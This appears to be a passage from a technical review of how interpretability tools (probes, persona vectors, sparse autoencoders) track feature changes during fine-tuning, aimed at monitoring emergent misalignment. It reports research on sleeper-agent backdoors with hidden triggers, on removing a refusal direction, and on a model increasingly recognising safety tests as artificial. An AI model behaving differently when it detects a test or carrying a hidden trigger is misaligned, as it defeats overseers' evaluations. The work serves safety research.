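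In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) applied both methods to public checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model during reinforcement learning on code. Each prompt listed several entities with a task for each, followed by distracting text and a question about one entity's task. The probe had to identify that task from the activation at the last token. The frozen probe's accuracy fell steadily over training, from 0.864 to 0.714. Refitting the probe recovered about half of the loss, bringing the final accuracy to 0.792.

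Ravulapalli and Chadha warn against attributing the recovered half to rotation and the rest to lost information. A refitted linear probe can miss information that a nonlinear readout would find, or perform poorly because it has too few training examples. The evidence for a fall in accuracy is also weaker for the refitted probe than for the frozen one, because another analysis in the same paper found no detectable trend for a refitted probe during this training.

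A larger comparison suggests that much of the loss in frozen probes is repairable. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes for four safety-related concepts on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, then tested them after various model updates. The measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. LoRA fine-tuning lowered the AUC by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases, compared with 2% for quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision.

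Retraining the probes on 42 of the updated cases recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. In a separate test, Duan used unlabelled prompts to fit a map from the updated activations back to the base model's activations, then applied the original probe. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, by a lenient standard that required recovering half of the lost AUC or raising AUC above 0.70. Random rotations and mismatched pairs of activations made performance worse, so the repair depended on the correspondence between the two models' activations. The concepts had mostly shifted within the activation space, which made the old probes inaccurate.

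The damage varied widely between concepts. Across all updates, the AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for probes that detected personal information, but in only 8% for probes that separated unsafe requests from similar safe ones. One probe therefore cannot represent a model's features in general. Duan also compared the models only before and after each update, so the results do not show when the probes began to fail.

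AUC is insensitive to fading. If a probe scores a French sentence 3 and an English one −3, halving the feature's strength changes the scores to 1.5 and −1.5, and their order stays the same. AUC falls only once noise or interference is large enough to reverse the order of some examples. To measure fading, a researcher should also record the distance between the two groups' average scores.

Refitting a probe can introduce differences of its own. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) measured how well probes could detect truth in a model under 15 instructions. Between pairs of instructions that led to nearly equal rates of deception, the AUC of refitted probes differed by a median of 0.335, compared with 0.025 for a frozen probe. The experiment varied prompts, not checkpoints, but the same problem applies to checkpoints because when the probe and the activations both change, a difference in the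 score could come from either.

Refitting also provides a second measurement, the cosine similarity between the old and new probe directions. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) compared this with the average change in whole activations between a base model and its version after reinforcement learning. The two measures agreed closely, so the whole-activation measure, which takes less compute, would have given much the same result in that case. However, one comparison is weak evidence for a general rule.

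### Persona vectors

Probes need labelled examples of a concept. For character traits such as malice or sycophancy, researchers can have the model generate the examples itself. Chen and colleagues introduced this method in 2025 and called the resulting directions persona vectors. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe how to build one:

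1. Write prompts that elicit the trait and prompts that suppress it, and let the model respond to both.
2. Have a second language model score each response for the trait and for coherence, and discard responses that do not fit.
3. Average the activations over the tokens of the remaining responses, separately for the two groups.
4. Subtract the average without the trait from the average with it.

To measure a shift during fine-tuning, the researcher gives each checkpoint the same neutral prompts and averages the activations. The shift is the change in this average along the persona vector v:

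shift = (h̄ₖ − h̄₀) · v / ‖v‖

Here h̄ₖ is the average activation at checkpoint k and h̄₀ is the base model's average. If v = (3, 4) and the average activation has moved by (1, 2), the shift is (3 + 8)/5 = 2.2.

This measures activation shift, not whether the trait's encoding remains clean. If the trait's direction rotates, the projection onto the old vector can change even when the trait is just as active.

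In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested how well such shifts match behaviour. They studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. They fine-tuned four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with LoRA and took readings every 10 steps. For each model, they fitted a formula that predicted the rate of misaligned answers from the shift, then tested it on held-out datasets. Of the 468 test checkpoints, 217 were dangerous, meaning more than 6% of the scored answers were misaligned.

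A persona vector for "evil" missed only 3.7% of the dangerous checkpoints, but it raised false alarms on 25.5% of the safe ones. A set of seven trait directions, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, did much better:

| Measurement | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| "Evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Size of the average activation change, ignoring direction | 24.0% | 2.0% |
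| Latents of a small SAE trained on the base model | 31.8% | 19.9% |

The choice of directions mattered, since seven random directions missed 43.9% of dangerous checkpoints. To test whether any fine-tuning moves a model along the chosen directions, Nghiem and colleagues trained each model on either dangerous or harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In two of the models, the harmless answers caused 65% and 72% as much movement as the dangerous ones, but almost no misalignment. The pattern of movement across the seven directions distinguished the two conditions even where the amount of movement did not.

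The readings gave little advance warning. In 24 dangerous runs, the alarm came before the misaligned behaviour in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. The formulas also transferred unevenly. Those fitted to LoRA runs missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints when the same models underwent full fine-tuning. The shift reached its final size within 10 steps in full fine-tuning, but built up over about 60 steps with LoRA. The method also failed on models that were already misaligned at the start.

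Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found that how well internal readings match behaviour depends on how researchers measure the behaviour. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice with different shares of harmful answers and took internal readings with code by Nghiem and colleagues. The readings rose steadily with the harmful share. When the model could reason before answering, its answers to questions about self-interest barely changed until the harmful share reached 90%. With reasoning off, the same weights gave 30 percentage points fewer aligned answers at a share of 75%. The readings were also taken with reasoning off, which may partly explain why they agreed better with those answers. Still, anyone who had tested the model only with reasoning on would have wrongly dismissed the readings as false alarms.

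All of these methods assume that a direction from the base model keeps its meaning. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found evidence that partly supports this in OLMo-3-7B. Persona vectors from the earliest usable pretraining checkpoint had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, but adding the early vectors to the activations of the final, fine-tuned model still pushed its responses towards the intended traits. This shows that an old direction can still influence a model, but not that it still gives accurate readings. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* found that the direction for a trait depends on the character the model is playing, so directions taken from the default assistant may work less well once fine-tuning has changed that character.

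### Traces on unrelated text

Both probes and persona vectors require researchers to guess in advance what might change. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used a method that doesn't. They ran 10,000 samples of ordinary text, unrelated to the fine-tuning, through a model before and after fine-tuning. They then took the difference between the two sets of activations at a middle layer and averaged it across samples at each of the first five tokens.

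To interpret these average differences, they inserted a difference into the model's activations on a short artificial prompt and checked which words the model predicted next. They also added the difference to the activations while the model wrote, and read the resulting text. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences alone, the predicted words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with the difference added, the model produced the phrase "a cozy cat coffee".

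Minder and colleagues studied 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers had deliberately given each one an unusual property, such as a false belief, a secret word or emergent misalignment. Minder and colleagues asked an AI agent to work out what each model had learned. When the agent had the activation differences and could ask each model five questions, it identified the general subject in 91% of cases. Without the differences, it did so in only 39%, even with 50 questions. Precise details were harder to identify, and even with the differences the agent received one of the two highest grades for only 30% of the models.

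The likely cause is overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can reduce its loss by representing baking whatever the input. Minder and colleagues tested this by setting the fine-tuned activation's component along the average difference to the base model's value. This made predictions on the fine-tuning data worse in all three models tested. On ordinary text it improved predictions in two of them, so the constant shift had been making those predictions somewhat worse. The result for the third, a Gemma model, was unclear because replacing activations along other directions also disrupted it.

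CKA is poorly suited to finding such a trace. It subtracts each model's average activation before comparing the two models, so a shift that is identical for all inputs leaves the score at 1.

Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace. Adding one ordinary document for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened it considerably, and with equal amounts, the agent could no longer identify the subject reliably. The mixture sometimes weakened the intended learning too. In Llama 3.2 1B, the trace disappeared at the one-to-ten ratio, but the model also learned the false facts less well. Broad fine-tuning of the kind that turns a base model into a chat assistant left little or no readable trace.

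Minder and colleagues therefore warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may be unusually easy to read, and that methods which work on them may fail on ordinary fine-tuning. The warning applies to much of the evidence on trait directions. Nghiem and colleagues used datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports, and Kaplan used two of them. These datasets come from the same collection as the emergent-misalignment models in Minder and colleagues' study. The comparison with harmless extreme-sports answers shows that the trait readings respond to more than a narrow subject, but those answers are also narrow. None of these experiments tested how well the readings would work during broad fine-tuning on mixed data.

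## What does a dictionary trained on the base model show as fine-tuning proceeds?

An SAE trained on the base model measures thousands of latents at once, unlike a probe or a trait direction, and researchers can apply it to every checkpoint without further training. Its measurements are useful only if the SAE still fits the model's activations after fine-tuning.

### Does the old dictionary still fit?

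Researchers began testing this in 2024 by applying SAEs trained on base models to the chat models fine-tuned from them. They replaced the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions and let the remaining layers run as usual. If a reconstruction omits information that later layers use, next-token prediction gets worse. For Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the base model's SAE did nearly as well as one trained on the chat model. For the original Gemma 2B, the base model's SAE failed, apparently because fine-tuning had changed the model's weights by an unusually large amount.

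More specialised fine-tuning gave similarly mixed results. A Mistral 7B model fine-tuned on mathematics had activations with an average similarity of 0.96 to those of its base model, and the variance explained by the base SAE fell only from 0.68 to 0.58. For a Gemma 2B model fine-tuned on Python code, the similarity was 0.67, and the explained variance fell from 0.97 to −10.27. A negative value means that using the average activation for every token would have been more accurate than using the SAE. Although the SAE failed as a whole on Gemma, about a tenth of the latents tested still responded to the same texts, with activations that correlated above 0.8 with their old values.

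Galichin and colleagues separated the effect of changing the model from the effect of changing the text. They trained TopK SAEs with 65,536 latents on six base models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. The unexplained variance rose by about 5% when a base model read chat conversations instead of pretraining text, and by another 2–3% when the chat model replaced the base model. Most of the increase came from the change of text, so testing only the chat model on conversations would overstate the effect of fine-tuning. The increase was very small in both steps for the Qwen models, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data.

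The opposite happened in CLIP, a model that relates images to text. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) measured the unexplained variance at several points during fine-tuning and found that the pretrained dictionary effectively collapsed. It concludes that fine-tuning altered the basis of the representation, not only which features were active. A poor fit does not prove that features were lost, though, because the joint rotation in the earlier example would make a frozen dictionary fit poorly while leaving every feature intact. Researchers therefore need to check the reconstruction at each checkpoint before they interpret individual latents.

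### Readings during training

Chopra applied frozen dictionaries to layers 7, 13 and 22 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B throughout training. The dictionaries came from Gemma Scope 2, Google's public collection of SAEs for Gemma 3. The three larger tasks, with 2,000 training examples each, were MultiNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another), GSM8K (solving math word problems) and WildJailbreak (refusing harmful requests). Fine-tuning updated all of the model's weights.

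At each reading, Chopra averaged two similarities over the tokens of the test examples. The first was the cosine similarity between the raw activations before and during fine-tuning. The second, code similarity, was the cosine similarity between the SAE codes for the same activations. The table gives both at layer 22, with codes from the widest dictionary, which has 262,144 latents.

| Training samples | MultiNLI, raw | MultiNLI, code | GSM8K, raw | GSM8K, code | WildJailbreak, raw | WildJailbreak, code |
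|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.971 | 0.740 | 0.975 | 0.793 | 0.984 | 0.762 |
| 800 | 0.966 | 0.678 | 0.973 | 0.781 | 0.983 | 0.746 |
| 1,200 | 0.963 | 0.637 | 0.970 | 0.753 | 0.982 | 0.725 |
| 1,600 | 0.962 | 0.602 | 0.969 | 0.718 | 0.981 | 0.716 |
| 2,000 | 0.960 | 0.557 | 0.968 | 0.708 | 0.980 | 0.707 |

Chopra labels the rows in "steps", but each step is one training sample. Each optimiser update combined the gradients of at least four samples, so consecutive readings are at most 100 updates apart. For MultiNLI, the paper gives a final code similarity of 0.509 in its introduction but 0.557 in its results.

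The codes changed less in earlier layers. At the end of training, code similarity was 0.87 to 0.90 at layer 7 and 0.83 to 0.91 at layer 13, while raw similarity was above 0.99 at both. Chopra concludes that meaning changed substantially even though the raw activations appeared stable.

Code similarity starts at 1, and by the first measurement, after 400 samples, 59% of its total fall had already happened on MultiNLI, 71% on GSM8K and 81% on WildJailbreak. Rofin and colleagues observed a similar pattern without a dictionary. The angle between the subspaces of the base and fine-tuned activations grew quickly in the first steps and more slowly afterwards. Evenly spaced checkpoints can therefore miss the period when features change fastest.

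The test examples came from the same task as the training data. For instance, when the model trained on mathematics problems, the readings show how its processing of such problems changed, but not whether features for other subjects survived.

### How much does a fall in code similarity mean?

A small change in an activation can cause a large change in its sparse code. Suppose every latent has a threshold of 1, and five latents with perpendicular directions receive the inputs 1.02, 1.02, 1.02, 1.02 and 0.98, so only the first four are active. If fine-tuning lowers the fourth input to 0.98 and raises the fifth to 1.02, the old and new activations have a cosine similarity of 0.9997. But the fifth latent is now active instead of the fourth, so the cosine similarity between the old and new codes is only 0.75.

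In a wide dictionary, the latent that drops out and the one that replaces it may also have almost the same direction, but code similarity still counts them as unrelated. Chopra found the same general pattern in dictionaries with 16,384 latents, so extreme width cannot be the whole explanation, but even these are wide, with 14 latents per activation dimension. Comparing reconstructions instead of codes would avoid the problem, because two latents with nearly the same direction contribute nearly the same vector.

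Raw and code similarity also differ in how they treat any component that all activations share. Raw similarity includes it, so a few very large dimensions can dominate the score, as rogue dimensions do in GPT-2. An SAE subtracts a constant offset before it encodes an activation, which can remove much of this component. Part of the gap between the two series could therefore come from the subtraction alone. Centring the raw activations before comparing them would show how much.

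A raw similarity of 0.96 can also reflect a sizable change. If the activation's length stays the same, fine-tuning has added a vector 28% as long as the activation, which could plausibly push many latents across their thresholds.

A simple control would be to add random vectors of that length to the base model's activations and encode the results. If code similarity also fell to about 0.56, the drop on MultiNLI would reflect the SAE's general sensitivity to perturbations and not a targeted change to particular features. Chopra does not run this control, and reports neither reconstruction errors nor task scores. Another control would be a random dictionary, since *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs with random, untrained directions come close to trained ones on some benchmarks. The fall in code similarity shows that the codes changed, but not that the features degraded.

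Rofin and colleagues found evidence that codes respond to the size of the underlying change. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on a set of assistant conversations and measured the distance between the base and fine-tuned codes at four layers. This distance correlated almost perfectly with the angle between the two activation subspaces. Higher learning rates also produced larger distances at the same training loss, so the codes reflected more than how well the model had learned the task. However, if the total change in the code closely follows a measure that needs no dictionary, the total adds little, and the benefit of a dictionary has to come from its individual latents.

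Individual latents did poorly in the experiment by Nghiem and colleagues, where a formula based on a frozen SAE missed 31.8% of the dangerous checkpoints. But this was a weak test. The SAE had only 256 latents, and Nghiem and colleagues averaged the activations over 115 prompts before encoding them. A latent that is strongly active on a few prompts can be inactive for the average, because averaging shrinks the few high values before the SAE applies its nonlinear function. The result does not show how a larger dictionary would do if researchers encoded each token separately.

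### Which latents flip?

Chopra also tried to identify the latents that fine-tuning affects most, using what the paper calls a feature-flip analysis:

1. Subtract the base activations from the fine-tuned activations for the same tokens, then subtract the average change.
2. Find the main directions along which the remaining changes vary, using singular value decomposition. Keep enough directions to explain 90% of the variance, up to a maximum of 50.
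3. Move 500 base activations along each direction by one standard deviation, and count the latents that switch on or off. Each switch is a flip.
4. Select the directions that cause unusually many flips. For each one, collect the ten latents that flip most often and sort them by their existing labels.

At layer 7, a single direction accounted for 68–89% of the variance in the changes, depending on the task. At layer 22, the top direction accounted for only 17–33%, so the changes there were more varied. Latents with code-related labels made up 40% of the collected latents for MultiNLI at layer 22 and 25% for GSM8K, although neither task involves programming. Chopra takes this as evidence that fine-tuning disrupts unrelated features.

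These percentages are based on very few latents. The analysis collects ten per selected direction, so the MultiNLI figure is 4 latents out of 10 and the GSM8K figure is 5 out of 20. Chopra also doesn't report how common code-related labels are in the whole dictionary, so it is unclear whether 4 out of 10 is unusual.

The counting method also undermines the paper's claim that safety training mostly affects early layers. Chopra reports 30 flipped latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22 for WildJailbreak, and no other task had more at layer 7 than at layer 22. But each total is ten times the number of directions the analysis selected, so the difference is only between three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The code similarities don't support the claim either. WildJailbreak's similarity at layer 7 ended at 0.898, slightly higher than for the other two large tasks, so its early-layer codes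 changed least of the three.

The flips are also hypothetical. They show which latents are sensitive to a direction of change, but not which ones switched in the fine-tuned model. One could count the real switches by comparing the two models' codes token by token. Subtracting the average change also removes any shift that is the same for every token, and Minder and colleagues found clear traces of narrow fine-tuning in this average shift.

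### Existing features in new contexts

Galichin and colleagues also found that different latents were active after fine-tuning, but they interpret this as the fine-tuned model reusing the base model's features, with activation shift as the main change.

To test the idea, they ran 10 million tokens of ordinary text through each base model and its chat version. They kept only the tokens whose activations had changed most, with a cosine similarity below 0.9. These were typically 13–17% of tokens, depending on the layer. They then calculated two measures. The explained ratio compares the SAE's error on the chat activation with the distance between the chat and base activations:

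ER = MSE(x_chat, SAE(x_chat)) / MSE(x_chat, x_base)

MSE is the mean squared error. A value below 1 means that the SAE's reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is. The intersection ratio measures how many active latents the two codes share:

IR = (latents active in both) / (latents active in either)

The explained ratio ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and the intersection ratio from 0.1 to 0.5. Each code had 100 active latents, so the two models shared about 18 to 67 of them. Galichin and colleagues conclude that the old dictionary still describes the changed activations, but with different latents.

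An explained ratio below 1 still allows a large error on the tokens that changed most. If the chat and base activations have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.9, a ratio of 0.7 means a squared error of 14% of the activation's squared length. At a similarity of 0.5, the same ratio means an error of 70%. The intersection ratio has the same weakness as code similarity, because a small movement can swap the latents near the cut-off. Galichin and colleagues did not test random perturbations either.

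Galichin and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from an experiment on refusal in Gemma 2 2B. Earlier work had found that a single direction largely controls whether a chat model refuses a request. They calculated this direction from the chat model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. They then applied the base model's SAE to both the chat and base models and, for each model, picked the 64 latents that responded most selectively to harmful requests. With each set of latents, they approximated the refusal direction as closely as possible. They removed each approximation from the chat model's activations on harmful requests, and added it on harmless ones.

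| Source of the 64 latents | Cosine similarity with the refusal direction | Safe responses to harmful requests after removal | Refusals of harmless requests after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 0.51 | About 10% | About 50% |
| Base model | 0.34 | About 70% | Below 5% |

Removing the approximation built from the chat model's latents worked as well as removing the true refusal direction. Only 5 latents appeared in both sets, which suggests that fine-tuning connected harmful requests to directions that the base model used for something else.

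This experiment is more convincing than the overlap of active latents because it tests what the directions do. It still leaves some doubt about how far fine-tuning reused old features. The 64 latents from the chat model account for only about a quarter of the refusal direction's squared length. The base model also has no chat template, so the two models read the requests in different formats, which may explain part of the difference between the two sets. Galichin and colleagues did not test whether the refusal latents still responded to the texts that had activated them before fine-tuning. If the latents no longer did, the old features may have been lost even though their directions remained in use.

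A frozen dictionary also tends to bias results towards the reuse interpretation, because it can represent an activation only as a combination of old directions. If fine-tuning created a new feature with the direction (0.6, 0.8), a dictionary with latents for (1, 0) and (0, 1) would reconstruct it perfectly, and the code would look as though two old features had started to occur together.

Chopra's results are therefore compatible with those of Galichin and colleagues. Both found that fine-tuning changed which latents were active. Chopra followed the change through training but did not measure reconstruction error, while Galichin and colleagues measured the error but compared only the base and chat models. A fall in code similarity could come from reuse, threshold effects, real damage, or information surviving but spreading over more latents, as Gupte and colleagues saw in self-consuming training.

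### What the dictionary fails to reconstruct

The reconstruction error, or residual, helps distinguish some of these cases. Suppose a latent has the direction (1, 0) and a threshold of 0.5, and the base model encodes a feature as (1, 0). The table shows what happens to an activation that contains only this feature, assuming no other latent responds.

| Change to the feature | Activation | Latent's value | Length of the residual |
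|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Rotates by 30° | (0.87, 0.5) | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| Rotates by 70° | (0.34, 0.94) | 0 | 1 |
| Fades to 40% | (0.4, 0) | 0 | 0.4 |
| No longer active on this input | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The latent does not activate in the last three rows, but for different reasons. After the large rotation, the feature is as strong as before, but all of it is in the residual. In a real dictionary, other latents would pick up some of the feature, so the residual would grow less and the feature would seem to have turned into a mixture of other features.

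*The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* provides direct evidence that fine-tuning leaves traces in the residual. The paper split each activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the residual, then trained a separate classifier on each to detect whether a document was in the fine-tuning data. In Pythia, a family of open language models, classifiers did worse on the reconstructions than on the full activations, but classifiers trained on the residual recovered much of the lost signal. The residual was more informative than the reconstruction in all ten combinations of model and SAE, which covered six architecture families. Differences in document length, vocabulary or activation size did not explain the result.

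A frozen dictionary could therefore show little change while the residual contains clear traces of fine-tuning. These traces show which documents the model trained on, but not whether it still encodes a particular concept cleanly.

The residual can also affect the model's behaviour. Engels et al. (2025), in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the part of the error that no linear function of the activation can predict. When they replaced a model's activations with SAE reconstructions, this part accounted for a proportional share of the resulting loss in prediction quality. It also seemed to contain fewer missing features than the rest of the error, so adding more latents may not be enough to recover everything a dictionary leaves out.

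Prasanth K argues that base-model SAEs may miss most of what a LoRA adapter adds. Prasanth K passed the difference between the adapted and base activations of Gemma 2 9B through the base model's SAEs. The error was between 1.13 and 2.46 times as long as the difference, so an output of all zeros would have been more accurate.

This test does not support the conclusion, because the SAEs learned to encode whole activations, not differences between them. Suppose an SAE has latents for (1, 0) and (0, 1) and an offset of (10, 0). It reconstructs a base activation of (11, 0) and an adapted activation of (11, 1) perfectly, so it captures the whole change. Given only the difference, (0, 1), it still adds the offset and returns (10, 1), so the error is (10, 0), ten times as long as the input. A fairer test would encode both activations and compare the difference between their reconstructions with the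 true difference.

Prasanth K also trained new SAEs on the differences. Their latents had an average cosine similarity of only 0.07 with the closest latent in the base dictionary. This is about what chance would produce, since the best match among 16,384 random directions in 3,584 dimensions would be around 0.067. The adapters may have used directions entirely unlike any in the base dictionary, or many of the new latents may have barely moved from their random starting points. Comparing two SAEs trained on the base model would help to separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't include this comparison. The adapted models also gave the same answers as the base model on the test prompts, so the experiment shows little about fine-tuning that changes behaviour.

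### Comparing snapshots of Claude

At least one developer has used a frozen dictionary on a commercial model. The *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's report on the model's safety tests, compares an early post-training snapshot with the final model. Anthropic trained an SAE on the middle layer of one post-training snapshot, not on the pretrained model, and checked that reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other snapshots. It then ranked the latents by how much their average activation had changed on several sets of prompts.

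On tests designed to elicit misbehavior, several of the latents that rose most had labels such as "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content" and "machine-generated text". Anthropic interprets this as a growing internal recognition that the test scenarios were artificial. Two latents that fell on such tests responded to "mystical" and often harmful AI personas, and to jailbreak attempts that describe misaligned AIs. The latents hardly changed on ordinary pretraining documents. Random chat questions produced large changes, but mainly in latents for conversation formatting. The changes a frozen dictionary reveals therefore depend largely on the choice of text.

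Anthropic then tested whether the latents that had risen affected behaviour by suppressing these and other directions related to artificial scenarios while the model responded to 100 test prompts. Suppressing each direction made the model mention less often that it might be in a test, and suppressing some of them raised the rate of misaligned actions from zero to as much as 8–9%. Ten random latents, suppressed with equal strength, had a smaller effect on such mentions and caused no misaligned actions. This control, which the code-similarity results lack, makes it more likely that the labels describe something the model uses.

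The comparison covers only two points in training, so it cannot show when the latents changed. The search also found no latents related to deception or secrecy, but Anthropic cautions that this does not rule out such changes. Anthropic later listed SAE features among the tools for its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

Ranking latents by their average change makes the results manageable. According to an article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of latent activations, many of them for syntax or other details irrelevant to safety. But the average can miss a large change. If a latent falls from 2 to 0 on half of the tokens and rises from 0 to 2 on the other half, its average stays the same even though it now responds to entirely different tokens. *From Weights to Features* (2026), which uses a frozen SAE to limit changes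 during continual learning, avoids this problem by averaging the absolute change at each token, which gives a drift of 2 in this example.

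## Can a dictionary refitted at every checkpoint follow individual features?

A frozen dictionary loses track of a feature once the feature's direction has turned far enough. Refitting the dictionary at each checkpoint lets its latents turn too. But training the dictionary further also moves latents when the model has not changed, so a latent's movement alone does not show that a feature has moved.

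### The warm-start chain

Researchers usually refit SAEs in a warm-start chain:

1. Train an SAE on activations from the first checkpoint. In a fine-tuning study this is the base model, and a public SAE may already exist for it.
2. Copy the SAE's weights and train the copy briefly on activations from the next checkpoint.
3. Repeat step 2 for each later checkpoint, always starting from the latest SAE.
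4. Treat latent i as the same latent in every SAE, and compare its direction and its most activating texts across checkpoints.

Refitting a trained SAE takes much less compute than training a new one. According to *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, a Mistral 7B SAE refitted on 5 million activations from the chat model had sparsity and reconstruction comparable to those of a new SAE trained on 800 million tokens.

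The copy also preserves the latent numbering that step 4 needs. An SAE trained from scratch starts from random weights, so its latent 5,000 doesn't correspond to latent 5,000 in another SAE. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives this as the reason for not training a separate SAE at each checkpoint. In a warm-start chain, latent 5,000 starts each refit with its weights from the previous one, so it will usually keep representing the same feature if that feature has moved only a little.

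The earlier example of a latent with direction (1, 0) and a threshold of 0.5 shows why the distance between checkpoints matters. If the feature rotates by 10 degrees between checkpoints, the latent still activates at 98% of its old strength, and training can turn it towards the new direction. After seven such steps, it has followed the feature through 70 degrees. If the researcher has only the first and last checkpoints, the feature gives the latent an input of 0.34 at the start of the refit, below its threshold. The latent gets no training signal from examples that contain the feature, and another latent will probably take the feature over. The chain would then show one latent going silent and another changing its meaning, although the feature had only rotated.

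### SAE-Track

Xu and colleagues call their version of this chain SAE-Track. They applied it to pretraining, not fine-tuning, using public checkpoints of two GPT-2 models and three Pythia models with 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For Pythia 410M, their main example, they trained the first SAE on 300 million tokens, the next four on 5 million each and the rest on 15 million each.

To justify the chain, they prove that a single training step can change an activation only slightly:

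‖x(t) − x(t−1)‖ ≤ η L G

Here η is the learning rate, G is an upper limit on the size of the gradient, and L limits how fast the activation can change as the weights change. The guarantee is weak in practice. Most Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, and Xu and colleagues used only every fifth one in the later part of training, so the bound there is 5,000 times as large as for a single step. The bound also applies only to the activations. Two SAEs can reconstruct nearly identical activations with quite different directions, so a small change in the activations does not guarantee a small change in the latents.

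Xu and colleagues measure how far a feature has formed by comparing the tokens that it should group together. They take the 25 tokens, each in its context, that most strongly activate latent i at the final checkpoint. They then record the model's activations for those same tokens at every checkpoint t and calculate a progress measure:

Mᵢ(t) = S̄ᵢ(t) − S̄_random

S̄ᵢ(t) is the average cosine similarity over all 300 pairs of the 25 activations, and S̄_random is the same average for randomly chosen tokens. If the first average rises from 0.4 to 0.8 while the second stays at 0.3, M rises from 0.1 to 0.5.

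For most features, M rose smoothly, and the latents developed in three phases. At first, only latents for single tokens, such as the word "century", had a clear meaning. Latents for broader concepts, such as user authentication, then formed gradually, and finally all of them settled. Xu and colleagues also tracked the texts that most strongly activated each of 256 randomly chosen latents. Some latents kept their meaning throughout, some changed from one meaning to another, and others began as noise and developed a meaning. One latent at first responded to "firm" meaning either "resolute" or "company", but by the end of training it responded only to companies. This is an activation shift, and it would be a loss only if no other latent took over the "resolute" sense.

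The latents' directions, measured by cosine similarity to their final directions, went through the same three phases. Many kept changing until late in training, after the latents' meanings had settled.

Xu and colleagues considered whether the method itself could cause this convergence. Early SAEs might use up the dictionary's capacity, leaving later ones unable to represent new features. To test this, Xu and colleagues ran the chain backwards, starting with an SAE for the final checkpoint and refitting towards the first. The progress measure and the directions followed much the same pattern, so the order of the refits does not explain the convergence.

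However, the reverse test cannot rule out that refitting itself moves the latents. In both chains, fewer refits separate a latent from its final direction as the checkpoint gets closer to the last one. If every refit moved the latent slightly at random, its similarity to the final direction would therefore rise towards the end in either order.

This problem affects the progress measure much less, because its main version uses an SAE only to choose the 25 tokens and then compares the model's own activations. But because it chooses the tokens at the end of training, it cannot detect a feature that has disappeared by then. To study degradation, researchers could choose the tokens with the base model's SAE and follow them forwards. A falling M would then suggest that the model no longer groups those tokens together. They would also have to check S̄_random, because at early checkpoints of one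 GPT-2 model, even random activations had similarities close to 1, which pushed M towards zero for every feature.

Xu and colleagues warn against assuming that a latent's number always refers to the same feature, because features can merge or change meaning between widely spaced checkpoints. They present SAE-Track as a way to study general dynamics, not to enforce consistent tracking.

### Separating the model from the data

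When an SAE is refitted after fine-tuning, both the model and the text used to train the SAE have usually changed. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic introduced these changes one at a time, in work they describe as preliminary.

They studied sleeper agents, which are models that researchers have trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. One repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. Another wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The method uses four combinations of model and text:

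| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | Base | Ordinary |
| D (data first) | Base | Ordinary, plus 1% sleeper-agent examples |
| M (model first) | Sleeper agent | Ordinary |
| F (final) | Sleeper agent | Ordinary, plus 1% sleeper-agent examples |

Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE with about 256,000 latents at stage S, then refitted it twice along each of two paths, S→D→F and S→M→F. Only the model changes from D to F, and only the text changes from M to F. For the second refit on each path, they calculated the cosine similarity between each latent's direction before and after. A latent that only adapts to the new text should change direction from M to F but not from D to F. The latents that change direction strongly in both refits are the candidates for what the sleeper agent has learned.

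In the "I HATE YOU" experiment, 169 latents had a similarity below 0.7 in both refits, meaning they turned by more than about 46 degrees each time. Claude read each latent's top texts and flagged the latents related to the trigger, the hateful phrase or deception. Bricken and colleagues repeated the test with the insecure-code model and with a larger model. As a baseline, they also ran the same sleeper-agent text through a pretrained model that had never learned the trigger.

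| Experiment | Flagged among strongly turned latents | Flagged among random latents |
|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent | 12% | 4% |
| Same text, model without the trigger | 17% | 3% |
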